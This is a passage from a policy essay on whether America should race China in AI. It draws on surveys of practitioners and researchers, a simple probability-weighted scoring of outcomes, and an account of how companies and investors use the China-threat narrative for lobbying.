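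The practitioners disagreed just as much about what risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. Among them, 35% set the limit below 1%, 26% set it at 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give one. Of the 56 who gave both a limit and an estimate of the actual risk, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, and 16% put both in the same range. Yet when asked to choose between speed and safety, 29% leaned towards speed, 32% leaned towards safety, and 38% wanted a balance.

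Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited survey participants through professional networks, which may have attracted people already worried about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, supported the survey. The survey is better evidence that officials disagree than of how many hold each view.

### Which president, and when

A and B could share the same opinion of America and still give 80% and 40%, if A is thinking of an average president over the next few decades and B is thinking of Donald Trump. This probably explains part of the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' trust in their government on AI.

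Racing could also change which president gets the power. Suppose a strategist who otherwise agrees with A puts the chance of an open order at 45% if AI becomes decisive under Trump and 85% if it does so under his successor. If AI becomes decisive in 2031 whether or not America races, racing raises the score slightly, from 0.66 to 0.67. If racing brings the date forward to 2028, the score falls to 0.47. An admirer of Trump could swap the two percentages, which would make the earlier date a reason to race.

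Trusting the constitution also means trusting courts and regulators to act in time. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI by 2035. This forecast covers institutions in general, but it should worry anyone whose case for America depends on them.

People who want America to win can still oppose each other's policies because they disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 history of the lobbying published by Transformer, which covers AI policy, describes how key officials under President Biden came to expect that human-level AI would arrive soon and give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first, so denying China chips made sense to them. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that such AI was near. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of its imminent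 arrival "a distraction". David Sacks thought winning meant that the world ran on American technology, so he preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to giving China a reason to make its own chips.

Either policy could be right, depending on when AI becomes decisive. Jeffrey Ding points out that China could use a long delay to build its own chip industry. This is a reason to oppose controls if AI becomes decisive in 2045, but not if it does so in 2028. The practitioners' median forecast for human-level AI was 2032, which falls between those dates and doesn't clearly support either policy.

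### Whose future counts

A foreigner might value an open order in America much less, having no vote in it. Suppose a Brazilian accepts all of A's probabilities but scores an open order at 0.6 instead of 1, whichever country leads. Racing then lowers the total from 0.43 to 0.42. The Brazilian still prefers an American lead, but not by enough to accept the extra danger of racing.

People who count different generations can disagree in the same way. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects them to live comfortably under entrenched rule, might score such rule at 0.7. Racing would then be a mistake even with A's probabilities, because it would lower the total from 0.79 to 0.74. A utilitarian who thinks entrenched rule would waste most of a vast future might score it close to 0, and would then have more reason to race than A does.

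Nationality probably affects these judgements, though it is hard to separate from what people have read and lived through. Most Americans consider their country's leadership in AI crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, and men and older people rate its importance higher. But the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that in 2023 two-thirds of Americans preferred to share world leadership, while 22% wanted the United States to dominate. Chinese respondents were more divided, and many wanted China to dominate. The question was about leadership in general, so some Americans who preferred to share it may still want their country to dominate in AI.

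### Asking the experts

No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers or policy experts directly which country should lead. In the closest one, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers in autumn 2019, all of whom had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked how much respondents would trust various organisations to act in the public interest if each could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale was 0 (no trust at all), 1 (not too much), 2 (a fair amount) and 3 (a great deal).

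| Where researchers took their first degree | Trust in the US government | Trust in the Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.08 | 0.14 |
| Europe | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| China | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| All respondents | 0.94 | 0.38 |

The researchers trusted the US government more than the Chinese government, but they did not trust either much. They gave the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Those who had studied in China rated the Chinese government much higher than the others did, as one would expect if nationality matters. Only 19 of them rated the US government and 14 the Chinese government, so their slight preference for the latter could easily be chance. The European-educated researchers are more informative because most of them were presumably from neither country, and they clearly preferred the US government. The researchers gave these ratings during Trump's first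 term, but before most of the events that have since lowered opinion of the United States.

*Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine*, an older survey report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also found little faith in government among AI professionals. Only a minority trusted the US government and military to develop AI in the public interest. Respondents most trusted universities and their own employers.

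### Who gains from the race story

Those employers have often used China to argue for policies that would benefit them. Transformer traces the habit to 2017. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

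The story has since served several purposes:

- **Contracts.** Scale AI, whose chief executive told a House subcommittee that China was outspending America on AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- **Avoiding regulation.** In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would let China take the lead.
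- **Elections.** Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that would help China.
- **Copyright.** OpenAI's submission to Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser rules on training data.

Other companies profit from the opposite view. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Critics of the race have backers too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation has close links with Anthropic, once gave OpenAI $30 million, and has funded CSET and RAND.

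### Motives and evidence

The China threat is useful to companies, but that does not prove it false. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an October 2026 opinion piece, calls the threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation". It gives the example of Kevin O'Leary, a businessman who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah and who told CNN that Americans who wanted China to take over their democracy should "just stop building data centers".

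That doesn't follow. O'Leary has reason to say this whether or not it is true, so his saying it is almost no evidence either way. Palantir's profits don't make the camps in Xinjiang any less real. Common Dreams also argues that robot armies remain far away, which is a relevant objection no matter who makes it.

Motives matter more when we can't check a claim ourselves. Anyone can read a court ruling or a Chinese purchasing contract, but only an AI lab knows how good its unreleased models are. If a lab says that transformative AI is two years away and that it needs government help to stay ahead of China, we should be more sceptical than if it had nothing to gain. We also shouldn't treat repetition as evidence, because $100 million can get one argument heard much more often than another.

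Someone's investments do not always show whether they are sincere. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in an essay that the free world's survival depended on winning, then started an investment fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. Either a cynic or someone who believed the essay could have done this.

Transformer's best objection to the race story is that Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI, and that the government has not pooled the country's computing power for one large project. This is good evidence that China was not already in an all-out race, but weaker evidence about the future, since Beijing could change its plans after seeing what American models can do.

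American talk of a race might even help start one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when Trump's AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety. If China responded to an American race by racing too, America's chance of leading might rise only to 80%, not 90%. Even with A's other numbers, racing would then lower the score from 0.64 to 0.61.
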